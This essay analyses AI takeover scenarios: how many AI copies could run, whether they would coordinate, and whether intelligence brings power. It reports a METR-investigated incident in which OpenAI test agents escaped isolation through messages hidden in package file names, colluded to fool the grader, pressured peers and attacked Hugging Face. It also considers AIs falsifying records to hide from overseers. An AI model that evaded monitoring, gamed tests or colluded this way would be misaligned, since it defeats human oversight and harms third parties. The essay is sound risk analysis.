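Suppose hard problems kept every AI at the level of a very good human. Karnofsky's argument and the emulation case would be unaffected. The plot of *AI 2027* would lose its superintelligent successor, but the AIs could still gain influence and build robots, though more slowly and with a greater risk of being noticed. The early part of Yudkowsky and Soares's story would still hold. We can't apply this test to their claim that a superintelligence would find an unforeseen way to win, because nobody can say what steps it would take.

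Some steps in takeover stories probably do need smarter minds, not just faster or more numerous ones, such as designing technology that works the first time without testing, predicting exactly what particular people will do, and breaking sound encryption.

### How many copies could run?

Karnofsky's argument depends on the AIs being numerous. He reasons that training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already own enough hardware to run many copies. If training takes T operations and one copy needs r operations a second, the same amount of computation could run one copy for T/r seconds, or many copies for a shorter time.

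He takes both numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing human-level AI might need, partly by comparison with the brain. With T = 10³⁰ and r = 10¹⁴,

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

so the hardware could run about 317 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky notes that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces and their reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. His figure for r is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, but he says that using her central figures for both numbers would give even more copies.

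Nvidia's H100 chip, a common unit for measuring AI hardware, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it could run ten of Karnofsky's copies if it were never idle. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's total in January at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total grows 3.3-fold a year, which would have brought it to about 37 million by October.

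Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start instead from the supply of fast memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They use projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to calculate the number of chips, and from that the number of agents. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports their result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once with today's best models, or billions with cheaper ones.

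| Hardware | Source of the cost per copy | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware for the first human-level AI | Karnofsky | 317 million |
| All AI chips in January 2026 | Karnofsky | 150 million |
| All AI chips in October 2026, if the trend held | Karnofsky | 370 million |
| AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 | Li and Bye | 33–171 million |

The total looks about right, but two of the figures behind it don't. If each copy needed only as much hardware as Karnofsky assumed, the chips the world should have by the end of 2027 would run about 1.6 billion copies. Today's best models therefore need roughly 10 to 50 times as much hardware per agent as he assumed.

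A training run of 10³⁰ operations would occupy all the AI chips in the world for about ten months, so no company can have done one. If the first human-level AI takes only a thousandth of that training and each copy needs the same computing power to run, the developer's hardware will run 317,000 copies instead of 317 million, which is fewer than the millions Amodei expects. Several hundred thousand copies would still outnumber the staff of any AI company, but they would fall far short of the danger Karnofsky describes, in which the number of AIs is "in the same ballpark" as the human population.

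But the number could grow quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run agents is growing faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold over the same period. If one developer's population grew 4.6-fold every year, it would grow from 317,000 to 317 million in about four and a half years. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget could achieve the same increase in less than three years.

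Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates 7 million by dividing the number of word fragments AIs process in a day by the number a person would get through while reading, thinking and writing. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do. If takeover includes a task that no copy can do, having millions of copies won't help much. But an agent can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 1,800, so even 33 million agents could work as many hours as about 160 million people.

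### Defenders have AI too

Speed and copying help both sides. If rogue AIs had 1% of the world's AI computing and people controlled the rest, the defenders would have 99 AIs of the same quality for every rogue one, and could use them to look for security holes before an attacker did. But an attacker might need only one hole, so the defenders would have to find nearly all of them, and even a large majority of AIs might not be enough.

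Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies and governments doesn't help if the AIs on every side coordinate against humans. In that case, only the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans would matter. His conclusion follows, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the AIs would coordinate. Their alliance would have to include models from rival developers and the defenders' own security systems.

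His stronger reply to people who expect to see a takeover coming is that civil wars have warning signs too, yet people can start fighting very quickly once they see an opportunity to act together. He predicts scattered incidents in which AIs steal, lie or exploit security holes, but doesn't expect the world to give up AI because of them.

### Computers that other people control

People can switch off a computer, so AIs would have a harder time rebelling than humans would. Karnofsky agrees, but thinks a large population of AIs would find somewhere safe to operate. He suggests that a huge number could run in a small space, possibly underground.

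The electricity required makes this difficult if each copy needs as much computing hardware as he estimates. A million copies would need about 100,000 H100s. According to The Decoder, the world's 15 million H100 equivalents use over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice as much as New York City. At that rate, a million copies would use nearly 70 megawatts, and 317 million would use about four times as much as the city. Perhaps a few thousand copies could run unnoticed in a basement, but a population comparable to humanity's would need power stations and cooling so large that any government would notice. More efficient AIs would need less power, so this difficulty would be greatest at the start.

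The AIs might do better with another of Karnofsky's suggestions, which is to stay on a company's servers and falsify the records so that they seem to be doing their jobs. This would need no new power stations, but the AIs would have to keep up the deception for months or years while people and other software checked the results.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A developer's rogue copies would therefore have to rent, steal or buy most of the computing they needed from others. But it would also be harder to switch everything off, because thousands of chip owners in different countries would have to act. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic could control a much larger share within a few years.

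### Would the copies work together?

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate, but even copies of one model may have different aims. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some evidence of how large numbers of agents behave when nobody has told them to cooperate.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a computer-security test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 later attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they organised themselves. Over 50 agents joined their message board within hours of its first message, and by 13 July the group had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

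Many of the agents had received test problems that were impossible to solve, so they shared an interest in fooling the program that marked the test. They were not trying to take over anything. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. The agents also adopted signals such as HOLD and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, but they still duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

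Some agents risked their own chance of passing the test to run experiments whose results would help the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little time left and pressured them. METR thinks the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. But the group never found a general way to fool the marking program in the period METR studied, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The exact proportions are uncertain because the investigators had six days on site and sorted the records with AI agents that were often unreliable.

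This is evidence against the idea that separate copies will cooperate only if somebody designs them to. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but were generally inclined to help their peers. The agents weren't all copies of the same model, so they didn't have to be identical to cooperate.

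It doesn't show that AIs would cooperate against humanity. Helping the group here usually also helped an agent pass the test, but an agent's interests may differ from the group's in a long struggle for power. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a repost of the report, points out that one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

One refusal would matter much more if the agent had also told a human. Suppose a conspiracy has 1,000 members, each with a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) if they decide independently, but 99% if they are copies that always decide alike. Similar copies are therefore much better at keeping a secret than the same number of people, but their developer might also be able to make them all unwilling to conspire. Nobody knows how closely such decisions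 by real copies are correlated.

The incident also shows how much these agents depended on their operator's computers. Early on 12 July a large share of the runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified, and activity on the board fell sharply. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. The agents had been trying to pass a test, so this is weak evidence about how AIs that had prepared for a shutdown would fare.

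Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, was one of the investigators. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack a major warning shot and wrote that it might be the last one we get. The attack resembles the scattered incidents that Karnofsky predicted. However, 1,200 agents working for five days are far fewer than it would take to win a war, and they also had no factories or territory.

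### Intelligence and power

Even a very intelligent AI might not become powerful. Boaz Barak, a complexity theorist at Harvard, and his colleague Ben Edelman argued in a 2022 essay that AI will change the world but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess". Like Neil Lawrence, they believe that extra thinking helps less the further ahead one plans. As evidence, they point out that leaders of countries and large companies are not exceptionally intelligent compared with, say, scientists.

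They also distinguish AIs with short-term goals, such as writing a program that passes its tests, from AIs with long-term goals of their own. People can check short-term work and use it, so an AI with a long-term plan would face humans who already had excellent AIs working for them as engineers and analysts. Its only remaining advantage would be in long-range strategy, where they expect extra intelligence to help least.

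If they are right, this weakens scenarios in which one brilliant AI outwits everybody, but it has less effect on arguments that rely on the number of AIs. Karnofsky's AIs don't need unusual foresight, because they could use their advantage in labour to try many ordinary plans and expand the ones that worked. The events at OpenAI also suggest that short-term goals are less safe than one might hope. Each agent's goal would end with its test, yet hundreds of agents ended up in a joint project that lasted for days and harmed another company.

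In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans have much the same brains as prehistoric humans but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that people can stay in control by restricting what AIs are allowed to do, even if the AIs become very capable. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the riskiest parts of the economy, because laws and organisations change slowly.

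The conquistadors, whom Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement cites as people who won with relatively small advantages, fit this view quite well. When Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, he had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had already killed much of the population, so his success owed a great deal to things other than Spanish science and strategy. But an AI could look for allies too, and Karnofsky's scenario depends on it finding them.

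Karnofsky can also accept that intelligence isn't power, since his AIs get power in ordinary ways, through money, property and machines. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether people will hand these over, which no theorem about algorithms can settle. He expects companies to do so because it is profitable, while they expect regulation, caution and slow adoption to limit it.

Restricting AIs may be harder than it sounds, though. According to METR, 1,200 of the OpenAI agents organised with only permission to install software packages from a shared store. They did this by leaving messages for one another in the store's file names.
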